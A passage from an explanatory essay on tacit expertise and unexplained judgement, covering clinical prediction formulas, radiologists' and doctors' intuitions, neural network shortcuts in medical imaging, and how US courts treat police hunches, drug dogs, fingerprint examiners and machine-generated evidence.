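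In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, William Grove, Zald and colleagues later gathered 136 such comparisons, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In an earlier summary, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl described the formulas as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinicians.

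Clinicians matched the formula in nearly half the studies, so these results do not show that they lack skill. Kahneman and Klein point out that most of the tasks were noisy or very complex and offered only weak cues. People tend to miss weak cues and to be inconsistent in using the ones they notice. The studies found no cases in which clinicians overlooked a strong cue that the formula used. People generally find a strong cue when they get good feedback.

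In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed how much inconsistency reduces the accuracy of clinicians' judgements. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He had the profiles of 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that predicted that clinician's answers, then tested both on new cases. The formula, which used only the clinician's own habits and applied them the same way every time, was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

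Goldberg's result is encouraging for anyone dealing with experts who cannot explain their judgements, because his formula captured the clinicians' real skill without their having to give reasons. But this was possible only because all the information they had was in 11 numbers. Nobody could have built such a formula for sexing chicks in 1930 without first finding a way to record how a bead looks. A formula also needs a clear outcome to predict and plenty of similar past cases, and it may go wrong when conditions change. Where those things are available, as they are for small bank loans, there is little reason to rely on an expert's unexplained judgement, but elsewhere it may be the best option available.

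### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that an image looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested this by showing experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second each, enough for perhaps two glances. The radiologists rated each image from 0 (they would certainly recall the patient) to 100 (she was certainly normal), then marked on an outline of the breast where they thought the abnormality was.

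One of the researchers told WBUR (2016) that the radiologists classified about 75% of the images correctly when half showed signs of cancer. But they could not say where the cancer was. Even in the condition where they did best at this, they were right 21% of the time, which was no better than chance. So they were evidently not seeing a tumour and failing to describe it.

Four experiments narrowed down what the radiologists were responding to. They could have been detecting a mismatch between a woman's two breasts, so in one experiment Evans and colleagues made every pair mismatched by combining breasts from different women. The radiologists did worse but still beat chance. In another, they saw one breast at a time and beat chance even when shown the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other. In a third, they did about as well as usual with images that kept only the fine detail,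 and badly with blurred ones. In the last, they looked at small patches, each about an eighth of a breast. On a scale where 0 is guessing and they score about 1 with whole mammograms, they scored between 0.33 and 0.40 with patches that contained no tumour.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the cue is a feature of the texture, spread widely through the tissue, which experts have learned to recognise. The cue does not seem to be breast density, although denser breasts carry a higher risk of cancer, because the radiologists' ratings had almost no correlation with other radiologists' estimates of how dense the same breasts were. Nobody has a name for the feature yet. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that software can predict radiologists' first impressions by measuring features of the whole image, so the cue may eventually be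 named.

Later work supports the finding but doesn't suggest a strong signal. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, again found that radiologists beat chance, and that unlimited time gave no consistent advantage over half a second. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms, reported as normal, from women whose cancer was found only at a later screening. The radiologists still got some information from a glimpse. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that when 19 radiologists read 60 cases, each misread by one of its two original readers, the first impression added information to the radiologists' own careful reading.

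A radiologist's glimpse of a mammogram is far too weak a basis for diagnosing cancer. If she is right 75% of the time about women both with and without cancer, her impression that something is wrong has a likelihood ratio of 3. About 0.3% of women in ordinary screening have cancer, so her impression would raise the probability from 0.3% to about 0.9%. It would be useful as a reason to look again, since screening in North America misses 20 to 30% of cancers.

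### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

A family doctor who thinks "something is wrong with this child" is in a harder position than the radiologist, because serious infections are rare and she must decide that day. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues followed 3,890 children in Flanders who saw a doctor less than five days after falling ill (*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, 2012). Each doctor recorded the child's symptoms and a clinical impression based on them. The doctor separately noted any gut feeling, meaning a sense that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. A panel that did not know the doctor's opinion then used hospital records and follow-up to decide which children had been seriously ill.

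The doctors judged on clinical grounds that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of these later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctor had recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong about two of the six. Pulse reports that acting on every such feeling would have caught those two but also raised 44 false alarms. The chance of serious illness was about one in 560 for a child in this group, and one in 23 if the doctor also had the gut feeling.

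That is a likelihood ratio of about 25, which is remarkable for a feeling that the doctor could not justify. But it depends on two children, and if the doctors had missed one of them, the ratio would have been about 13. The feeling can also be partly explained. Van den Bruel and colleagues found that convulsions and the parents' worry that this illness was different from earlier ones were among its strongest triggers.

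Other studies are less favourable. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that a bad feeling was of limited use in predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when it came from a trainee, although a feeling that nothing was wrong did predict that the child was fine. In England, 518 clinicians assessed 8,394 children with coughs and chest infections for *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*. Their gut feelings followed from signs any doctor could list, such as wheezing, pallor and fast breathing, and were associated with more antibiotics and referrals. Once the researchers had adjusted for other factors, a gut feeling was not associated with the child coming back to the doctor. In that study, it apparently summed up what the doctor had already seen.

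The English and Flemish results could both be right. The listed signs had looked harmless in the Flemish group, so a gut feeling could add more. The outcomes differed too, since the Flemish study looked at serious infections and the English one at coughs that brought a child back to the surgery. Kahneman and Klein's conditions also give a reason for caution. A doctor sees worsening coughs every week in winter, but the Flemish doctors judged thousands of children harmlessly ill and were wrong about six, so any one of them might go for years without finding out whether a bad feeling had been right.

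### Networks that see what doctors do not

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and many of them judge well without giving reasons. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained one on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. It learned to estimate a patient's age with an average error of about three and a quarter years. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could also tell which was which 97% of the time. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for more than a century without noticing that they showed a person's sex.

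Poplin's team tested the network on new patients, but their photographs came from the same two collections as the training photographs. A network may do well on such a test by using some quirk of the collection. In a study published in 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues therefore tested a similar network on photographs from an eye hospital that had supplied none of its training data. The network's accuracy fell from about 87% to about 79%. Part of its skill seems to have depended on the original collection or the healthier eyes in it, but most of that skill carried over to the hospital's photographs.

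Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) then did for retinas roughly what Biederman and Shiffrar had done for chicks. They trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's and used software to highlight the parts of each image that affected its answer. From the highlighted images they made 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas might differ. Nine held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again in another. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and branching points, a larger area covered by vessels in one quarter of the retina, and a darker region around the optic nerve.

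The team also taught these differences to 26 eye doctors. Beforehand, the doctors had done no better than chance or than people with no training in the subject. Afterwards, they did significantly better. So at least part of the network's skill could be put into words and taught to people.

It is less certain that the network itself uses those five differences. They are real differences between men and women, but the network could be relying mostly on something else that the highlighted pictures did not reveal. Biederman and Shiffrar had further evidence that they had found the cue the professionals use, because the novices they instructed got the same pictures wrong as the professionals. If doctors who use the five differences made the same mistakes as the network, that would be a good reason to think the network uses them too.

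### The hospital in the X-ray

John Zech and colleagues (2018) studied a neural network that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at two American institutions. On new X-rays from the same institutions, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. On X-rays from a third hospital system, the figure was about 82%.

About a third of the X-rays from one institution showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the other. The team trained a network that identified the institution from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every X-ray from the first institution above every X-ray from the second, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 86%. The pneumonia network had also learned something about lungs, because it did better than chance at the third hospital. But a good part of its apparent skill came from recognizing the institution,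 which is no use to a doctor who already knows where the X-ray was taken.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a successful image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, because every picture of a horse in its training set had one. The classifier's makers had drawn their test pictures from the same set, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

People can also depend on a cue without knowing it until it goes missing. The birdwatchers in Horsey's story, who failed to recognise a common wader that had lost its tail, had presumably been relying on the tail. They wrongly took the bird for a rarity, but they did notice that it looked unfamiliar, and Kahneman and Klein consider noticing that a case is abnormal a mark of real expertise. Birdwatchers also generally think that an identification by overall look needs some objective check. The horse classifier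 had no such check, and would presumably have called a watermarked picture of a tractor a horse.

### Is a good record enough?

Some philosophers think that people can be justified in trusting a system that nobody understands. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argued this about computer simulations, which often involve far too many steps for anyone to follow. They based their view on Goldman's theory, called it computational reliabilism, and gave four sources of reasons to think that a simulation is reliable:

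- programmers have checked that the software solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- the results stay much the same when someone varies the assumptions;
- simulations of this kind have a history of successes and failures;
- experts in the subject have built and judged the simulation.

Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the view to medical AI in 2021. It requires more of the user than Goldman required of the believer, because the user is supposed to have reasons for thinking the system reliable. This puts the user in the position of a chick sexer who has read her own tallies, so even an internalist could accept the user's belief as justified.

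Medicine offers some support for trusting unexplained judgements that have been tested. Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they were right to do so because they had good evidence that it was effective. If a careful trial shows that patients do better when doctors follow a neural network's advice, it seems unreasonable to withhold that advice because nobody can explain it.

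Critics usually object that a record covers only the conditions under which it was collected. This is the generality problem again, with practical consequences. The pneumonia network was excellent at two institutions and mediocre at a third, and its scores at the first two did not indicate this. Durán and Formanek can answer that they never relied on past success alone, and that varying the conditions would have exposed the trouble. That is true, but nobody can vary every condition. Zech's team tried another hospital because they suspected that hospitals mattered. People choose sensible tests by guessing which cues a system might be using, so they need at least the beginnings of an explanation.

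Budding illustrates why success alone doesn't settle whether an unexplained judgement deserves trust. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may be going by the ears, which are pointed in cats and floppy in dogs, or by the pupils, which are slits in cats and round in dogs. Both rules fit everything it has done so far. Only an unusual picture, such as one of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils, would show which rule it uses.

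Eamon Duede argued in 2022 that trust in these networks also needs its own justification. Scientists rely on instruments and on human experts for different reasons, and he thinks neither set of reasons applies to deep learning. His view is understandable. People who use a thermometer usually have some idea why mercury rises when it gets warmer, and so some idea when the reading will be wrong. They also know roughly how human experts learn and what kinds of mistakes they make. A network can be right as often as a thermometer or an expert and still fail on a picture that a child would find easy.

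This limits what a user can infer from a record, but it doesn't make the record worthless, and an explanation would not remove the need for one. A hospital that wants to buy a pneumonia network should ask how well it did on images of similar patients from the hospital's own machines, and should keep checking its performance after buying it. Kahneman and Klein recommend the same for all algorithms that replace human judgement, but add that this is hard to do because people become less watchful once a machine is in charge.

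### When there is no fact to check

A chick's sex doesn't depend on what people think, but whether a story is gripping or a proof is elegant does. Judges of such qualities often agree without being able to state their standards. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of their judgement can be put into words.

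They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, together with 317 million judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of things, by upvoting a joke, for example, or accepting a paper. From these they set 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers would win prizes. For each task they built three predictors:

- One used only checks that a computer program can run, such as whether a change to some software makes a test fail.
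- One also used criteria stated in words, such as whether every step of a proof follows, with a language model to score each text on them.
- The full model had all of these scores and also learned directly from the texts and the judgements.

If the full model predicts better than the stated criteria do, it has learned something from the examples that is missing from the criteria. Spangher and colleagues call the difference the articulability gap, and they found one in every field they studied. Stated criteria accounted for at least 85% of the full model's advantage over guessing in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and for between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Jokes were fairly easy to explain, although the researchers had expected them to be among the hardest things.

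The gap between what the full model and the stated criteria could predict tended to be wider when more people took part in the judgement. In peer review, the stated criteria accounted for 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. When the two picked different papers as likely to be highly cited, the full model was right about four times as often as the stated criteria.

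A full model might owe its advantage to shortcuts, like the network that recognised hospitals. The researchers looked for these, for instance by testing whether the model was using the time of day a story was posted. They scored models on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. In predicting votes for short stories on the website Reddit, the full model began at 0.79 and fell towards 0.73 as they removed such clues. They estimated that a model using only stated criteria would not score above about 0.67, however many criteria they added. Shortcuts therefore explained roughly half of the full model's original lead in that task.

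What the criteria leave unexplained may not be tacit knowledge, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that it is. They took their criteria from existing rubrics or generated them with language models, and no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. An expert might quickly name what an automated search had missed, as Heimer Carlson did when he circled the bead. When two people read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, they noticed clear writing, surprising endings and new ideas, which are hard to define but can be put into words.

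The full model's record also means something different from a chicken sexer's, because hatcheries checked her verdicts against the birds, while the model's predictions could only be checked against other people's choices. On a mathematics website, tests of whether an answer was correct hardly helped to predict which answer the questioner would accept. A model that predicted accepted answers very well would therefore still be a poor guide to whether a proof is right.

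## What do courts require of experts who cannot explain themselves?

A court that relies on a bad judgement may send an innocent person to prison, so judges have had to work out when an unexplained judgement is good enough to act on. US courts have answered this differently for police officers, drug-sniffing dogs and expert witnesses.

### Police officers

One afternoon in 1963, a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden noticed two men on a street corner. He had patrolled the area for shoplifters and pickpockets for 30 years. He later testified that the men "didn't look right", but that he could not say exactly what had first drawn his eye to them. He watched them take turns walking past the same shop window and looking in, five or six times each. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them and patted them down, and he found two guns.

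In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), reprinted in edited form in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, the Supreme Court allowed police to stop someone briefly and pat them down for weapons on weaker grounds than the probable cause needed for an arrest. These grounds are now called reasonable suspicion. The officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", and a judge then decides whether those facts would have led a reasonably careful person to do the same. Judges should give weight to what an officer infers from experience, but not to a hunch.

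McFadden's first impression could not have justified the search, although he would probably have walked past the men without that impression. An officer may use a tacit skill to decide whom to watch, but to stop someone, he needs reasons he can state.

In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Court reversed the conviction of a man who had refused to identify himself to two officers in El Paso. One of them testified that the man "looked suspicious" but could not point to any facts to support this. The Court contrasted this testimony with that of a trained officer who can explain what is significant about conduct that would look innocent to anyone else.

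Two Border Patrol officers gave an explanation of that kind in *United States v. Cortez* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court case. They had repeatedly found footprints with a V-shaped tread among those of groups who had walked 30 miles from Mexico to a highway in Arizona. The tracks ran into obstacles that anyone would avoid in daylight, so the groups had come at night. The dates suggested a guide who preferred clear weekends, and the way the tracks turned at the road suggested a vehicle coming from the east. On the first clear night after three days of rain, the officers parked 27 miles east of the pick-up point. They looked for vehicles that could carry a group, and waited to see whether any came back about an hour and a half after passing them. When a camper truck did, they stopped it and found six migrants in the back and a man with V-patterned soles in the passenger seat.

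The U.S. Supreme Court had accepted that trained officers can draw conclusions from facts that mean nothing to other people, but the officers in question could explain every step. The agent in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) had something closer to an overall impression. He stopped a minivan on a remote dirt road partly because the driver slowed sharply and sat stiffly, the children's knees were oddly high, and the children waved for several minutes as if told to. An appeals court dismissed seven of his ten reasons, mostly because each had an innocent explanation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because facts that mean little separately can justify suspicion together. An officer therefore has to list his cues, but he doesn't have to explain how he weighed them.

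Critics quoted in LibreTexts' *Reasonable Suspicion* complain that this standard lets police stop almost anyone, especially in high-crime neighbourhoods. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), reprinted by Oxford University Press, the Supreme Court held that judges must require an agent to state the factors behind his suspicion, even if he took them from a standard profile of drug couriers. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall collected earlier cases in which agents had found it suspicious that a passenger left the plane first, last or in the middle.

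New York's police recorded about 4.4 million stops between 2004 and mid-2012, on forms with boxes for reasons such as "furtive movements". In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge found that officers had frisked someone in about half of these stops and had found a weapon in only 1.5% of the frisks. About 12% of the stops led to an arrest or a summons. Reasonable suspicion doesn't require an officer to be right most of the time, but these figures show that a stated reason guarantees little accuracy.

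### Drug dogs

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered how far police could rely on a drug-detection dog, a German shepherd called Aldo. A sheriff's officer had stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate and walked Aldo around it. Aldo signalled at the driver's door. The officer searched the truck and found none of the five drugs Aldo could detect, but he did find ingredients for making one of them, methamphetamine. He later stopped Harris again, and Aldo signalled again, but the officer found nothing of interest.

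Florida's highest court held that a drug dog's alert could never justify a search unless the police produced records of the dog's work in the field, including its false alarms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan argued that field records are often misleading. If a dog misses drugs, nobody searches the car, so nobody learns of the mistake. Hatcheries had the same trouble with female chicks that sexers called male. If a dog signals and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were well hidden or no longer there. Trainers in a controlled test know where the drugs are, so a court may presume that an alert justifies a search if the dog has done well in such tests, unless the defendant offers conflicting evidence.

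Kagan was right to prefer controlled tests, but Aldo's record was weaker evidence than it sounds. According to FindLaw's text, his monthly logs showed that he always found the hidden drugs and that he performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two possible grades. That is good evidence that he seldom missed drugs, but it doesn't show how often he signalled when there were none. If a dog never misses drugs but signals at one in ten clean cars, and 2% of the cars it sniffs contain drugs, only about 17% of its alerts will be correct. Police have usually noticed something suspicious before they bring out a dog, so the real share may well be higher, but a court that sees only the dog's successes cannot tell how reliable its alerts are.

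A dog's reported alerts can also depend partly on what its handler believes. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 dogs and their handlers search a church that contained no drugs or explosives, after telling the handlers that red paper marked some of the places where the target scent was hidden. The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, all false, and only 21 searches produced none. The study can't show whether the dogs were responding to their handlers or the handlers were seeing alerts that never happened. Harris argued in the Supreme Court that Aldo's training might not have included enough tests in which the handler didn't know where the drugs were, but the Court refused to consider this because he had not raised it at trial.

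### Why an officer must explain and a dog need not

Reliability alone does not explain why courts trust dogs more than officers' hunches. Aldo had taken tests with known answers, and hardly any police officer has had his hunches tested in that way. But if reliability were all that mattered, an officer could avoid giving reasons by showing that his hunches were usually right. In 2009 Max Minzner argued that judges should look at how often an officer's past searches had found what he expected. Courts do not generally ask for this information, and under *Terry* a good record would not by itself replace facts about the person the officer stopped.

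Another reason given in the *Terry* opinion, according to Oregon State University's text, is that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, means something only if a neutral judge can at some point examine what the police did. The Court also acknowledged complaints that some officers harassed minorities, particularly Black people. If a hunch were enough, an officer who stopped people because of their race could say that they had looked wrong to him, and a judge could not distinguish him from McFadden.

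Stated reasons make abuse easier to detect, even when they are poor evidence that the officer was right. A judge can reject them, a witness or a video can contradict them, and researchers can check them in bulk. Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff checked New York's forms this way in 2016 and estimated that in more than 40% of stops for suspected weapon possession, the chance of finding a weapon was below 1%.

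However, the reasons don't have to be the officer's real ones. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the driver committed an offence, even if the officer was hoping to find drugs. Judges ask whether the facts known to the officer would justify what he did, not whether they motivated him. This limits abuse because officers can't stop people without such facts, but drivers break minor traffic rules so often that an officer can usually find a violation.

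A dog is exempt from the requirement partly because its handler has already met it. The officer, not Aldo, chose Harris's truck, and he could cite its expired number plate. Since *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), police may not prolong a traffic stop to wait for a dog unless they already have reasonable suspicion. The sniff itself also intrudes little on the driver. *The Supreme Court Goes to the Dogs* (Owsley, 2014) explains that, under earlier decisions, a sniff alone does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

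So an alert can justify a search because it is reliable, while an officer has to give reasons mostly so that he can be held accountable. But accountability matters for dogs too, because an officer could use an alert, consciously or not, to turn his own hunch into probable cause. In 2011 the *Chicago Tribune* examined three years of roadside searches in the city's suburbs and reported that officers found drugs or drug equipment after 44% of alerts, but after only 27% when the driver was Hispanic. Leftover smells might explain some of the failures, but it is hard to see why they would mislead dogs so much more often when the driver was Hispanic. The best safeguard would be to test each dog and handler together, without telling the handler where the drugs are.

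### Experts in the witness box

An officer's search soon shows whether he was right about what was there. A jury may never learn whether an expert was right, so judges check expert evidence before the jury hears it. They apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong.

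In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals in the transformers he had worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice had developed cancer after massive doses. The trial judge excluded their testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision because the studies were too far removed from the experts' conclusion. A judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, or "ipse dixit".

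The experts in *Joiner* were scientists with studies to discuss. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan and a passenger had died. An engineer who had spent ten years at Michelin examined the tyre and concluded that it was defective. His method was to blame the owner if a tyre showed at least two of four signs of underinflation. He found traces of several signs but judged them too weak to count. The trial judge doubted that anyone could reliably draw such fine distinctions by eye, and the Supreme Court agreed that he could exclude the opinion.

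The Court also gave an example very close to the chicken sexer, a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. It said a judge might usefully ask whether others in his field would accept his preparation, and did not suggest that he would have to describe each smell. The rule-makers were more demanding when they revised Rule 702 the following year. They wrote in a note that witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how they applied it to the facts.

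A chicken sexer could satisfy the second of these demands with her hatchery record. She could partly satisfy the others by saying that she looked at the bead and sorted the chick the same way she sorts every other chick, though she might not be able to say what decided a difficult case. Since *Kumho Tire* lets judges choose suitable tests, a sensible judge would probably admit her opinion on an ordinary chick. Judges should exclude the opinion of an expert who has neither a record nor an explanation.

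Many judges nevertheless let weak experts testify and left the jury to decide how much their opinions were worth. An amendment in December 2023 was meant to stop this by requiring the side offering an expert to show the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets every requirement of the rule. The committee had also considered a special rule for forensic experts, the first topic at the *Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019). Instead, it advised in the official note that such experts should not claim to be 100% certain if their method is subjective, and that judges should get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

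### Fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged mark left at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person. They can point to matching ridges, but no fixed rule determines how much similarity is enough, so they make the final decision by trained judgement. For most of the twentieth century, courts accepted this judgement based on the examiners' experience. But examiners seldom learn whether they were right in real cases, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein look for.

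In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, reported on forensic methods of this kind. It concluded that experience, certification and good professional practice cannot replace measurements of how often examiners are wrong. Where a method depends on human judgement, PCAST treated the examiner as a "black box", as courts had already done with Aldo. It said researchers should give many examiners samples whose source is known and count the mistakes, whether or not anyone understands how the examiners decide.

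The best study PCAST had for fingerprints was by Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011), some of whom worked for the FBI. They recruited 169 examiners and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Some pairs came from the same finger, and the rest were meant to be as hard as those an examiner gets from searching a database of 58 million people. The examiners first decided whether the latent print was clear enough to use. If it was, they could call the pair a match, rule out a match or say they could not tell.

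When the latent print was good enough for an identification, the examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, or about 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 450 of 5,969 comparisons of the same finger, or 7.5%. Only five examiners declared a false match, but 85% wrongly ruled out a match at least once. Since the examiners correctly declared a match in about 61% of same-finger comparisons, a declared match had a likelihood ratio of roughly 400. A ruling that the prints came from different fingers had a ratio of only about 12, so it is much weaker evidence for a suspect than a declared match is against one.

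Even a ratio of 400 may not be enough by itself. If a suspect is one of 1,000 people equally likely to have left a print, and there is no other evidence, a declared match raises the probability that he left it to just under 30%.

PCAST calculated the false-match rate differently, leaving out comparisons in which the examiner reached no conclusion. It also reported how high the true rate could plausibly be, given the size of each study.

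| Study | False matches among conclusive comparisons of different sources | Upper limit of the 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, Ulery and colleagues | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Bullets and cartridge cases, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

Most of the Miami-Dade errors looked like clerical slips, and without them the error rate would have been about 1 in 140. PCAST was reluctant to exclude them, since a slip in a real case would harm the suspect just as much. It accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method, provided juries hear about the errors. It did not yet accept firearms comparison, which had been tested in only one well-designed study, and it rejected identifying people from bite marks.

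Ulery and colleagues also found that no two examiners made a false match on the same pair of prints, so a second examiner working independently would have caught all six mistakes. But second examiners do not always work independently. In 2004, after the Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a print from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners, who knew what their colleague had decided, confirmed the match, and so did an expert acting for Mayfield.

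### The reply from examiners and prosecutors

The Justice Department immediately announced that it would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit. The FBI criticized the report for making broad, unsupported assertions, and the National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, called it scientifically irresponsible. In a longer reply published in 2021, the department denied both that black-box studies that follow PCAST's design are the only way to show that a method is valid and that the error rates from such studies apply to real cases.

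The department had a point about error rates, because in a laboratory a colleague usually checks a match before anyone reports it, whereas Ulery's examiners worked alone. But the study could also have made examiners look better than they are. They were volunteers who knew they were being tested, and they could avoid a mistake by saying they could not tell. An average is also a poor guide to a particular witness. When Austin Hicklin and colleagues later tested 156 examiners, the rate of false matches was again low, at 0.2%, but one examiner made most of them.

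These are good reasons to run better tests, ideally by slipping samples with known answers into a laboratory's ordinary work. They don't show that experience can replace testing. An examiner who has never learned of a mistake may have made none, or may have made some and never heard about them, and she cannot tell which from memory.

Most judges still admit fingerprint and firearms evidence, but some now limit what the expert may claim. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury, without any caveat, that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

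### Evidence from machines

If an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 applies to her opinion. But the rule does not clearly apply if a party presents the system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. The draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

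Some commenters thought the rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said criminal courts were already seeing such evidence. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee then rewrote the draft in May 2026, as its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, reported to the judiciary's main rules committee (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The new version would ordinarily require a party to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

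Under the draft note, a judge should usually find that a party has not shown a system to be reliable if nobody can explain its answers. The party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The judge would also consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer ran them. Zech's pneumonia network, which did worse at an unfamiliar hospital, shows why those questions matter.

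This is much the same standard that Aldo had to meet and that PCAST proposed for fingerprint examiners. The note also compares unexplained AI with testimony based on experience, and quotes the requirement from 2000 that such witnesses explain themselves. It would be odd to exempt a well-tested machine from that requirement but not an equally well-tested person. One difference is that a lawyer can cross-examine a person. Furman's committee worried that jurors might trust a machine simply because it is a machine, so the draft note advises judges to consider warning them against this.

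The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee did not send the new version out for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee heard from panels of experts on 15 October, and that the experts struggled to distinguish AI output from the output of ordinary software. In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project. For now, a party in federal court can offer an AI system's answer without an expert, and no rule clearly requires the party to show how often the system is wrong.

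## What should people do when they disagree and some of the evidence is private?

When two people disagree about religion, politics or philosophy, nobody can exclude their evidence the way a judge can exclude an expert who has neither an explanation nor a track record. Each may think he has private evidence that he cannot put into words, and philosophers disagree about whether this entitles him to keep his view when someone equally capable rejects it.

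### Van Inwagen and Lewis

Peter van Inwagen thinks nobody could act freely if earlier causes determined everything people do. David Lewis disagreed. They discussed the problem at length, and van Inwagen was certain that Lewis understood all his arguments. In a 1996 essay, *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen asked how he could be justified in holding a view that someone of Lewis's ability rejected. Lougheed (2019), in *Disagreement and Change of View*, quotes van Inwagen's best guess that he had an insight Lewis lacked.

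Van Inwagen developed the idea in *We're Right. They're Wrong*, a chapter of *Disagreement*, edited by Feldman and Warfield (2010). He starts from the principle that the same evidence cannot make it rational to accept a claim and also rational to accept its denial. So if he and Lewis had the same evidence, at least one of them was irrational. Van Inwagen was unwilling to say this of either of them, and he could hardly explain the disagreement by saying that Lewis lacked ability. But they had the same evidence only if all evidence for a philosophical view is public, the sort a person could write down in an essay. If some of van Inwagen's evidence was private, both of them could have been rational.

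One of his examples of private evidence is that he sometimes knows his wife is angry when nobody else does, and cannot say how he knows. He also cites chicken sexers, though he wasn't sure they existed, because students who had grown up on farms gave him conflicting reports. Mathematicians are often certain of a result before they can prove it, and since they often find a proof later, he thinks they probably had some evidence all along. In his own case, he imagines that a "neural quirk" lets him see that one proposition follows from another, and that Lewis lacks this quirk though his mind is just as good in general.

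These examples make it plausible that private evidence exists, but each offers a way to check the judgement that the dispute about free will lacks. Van Inwagen can ask his wife whether she is angry, a hatchery can cut the chick open, and a mathematician can look for a proof. The mathematical example is also weaker than it seems, because people tend to remember the hunches that someone later proved and forget the ones that came to nothing. One of van Inwagen's examples is Kurt Gödel's conviction about how many real numbers there are, a question that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle.

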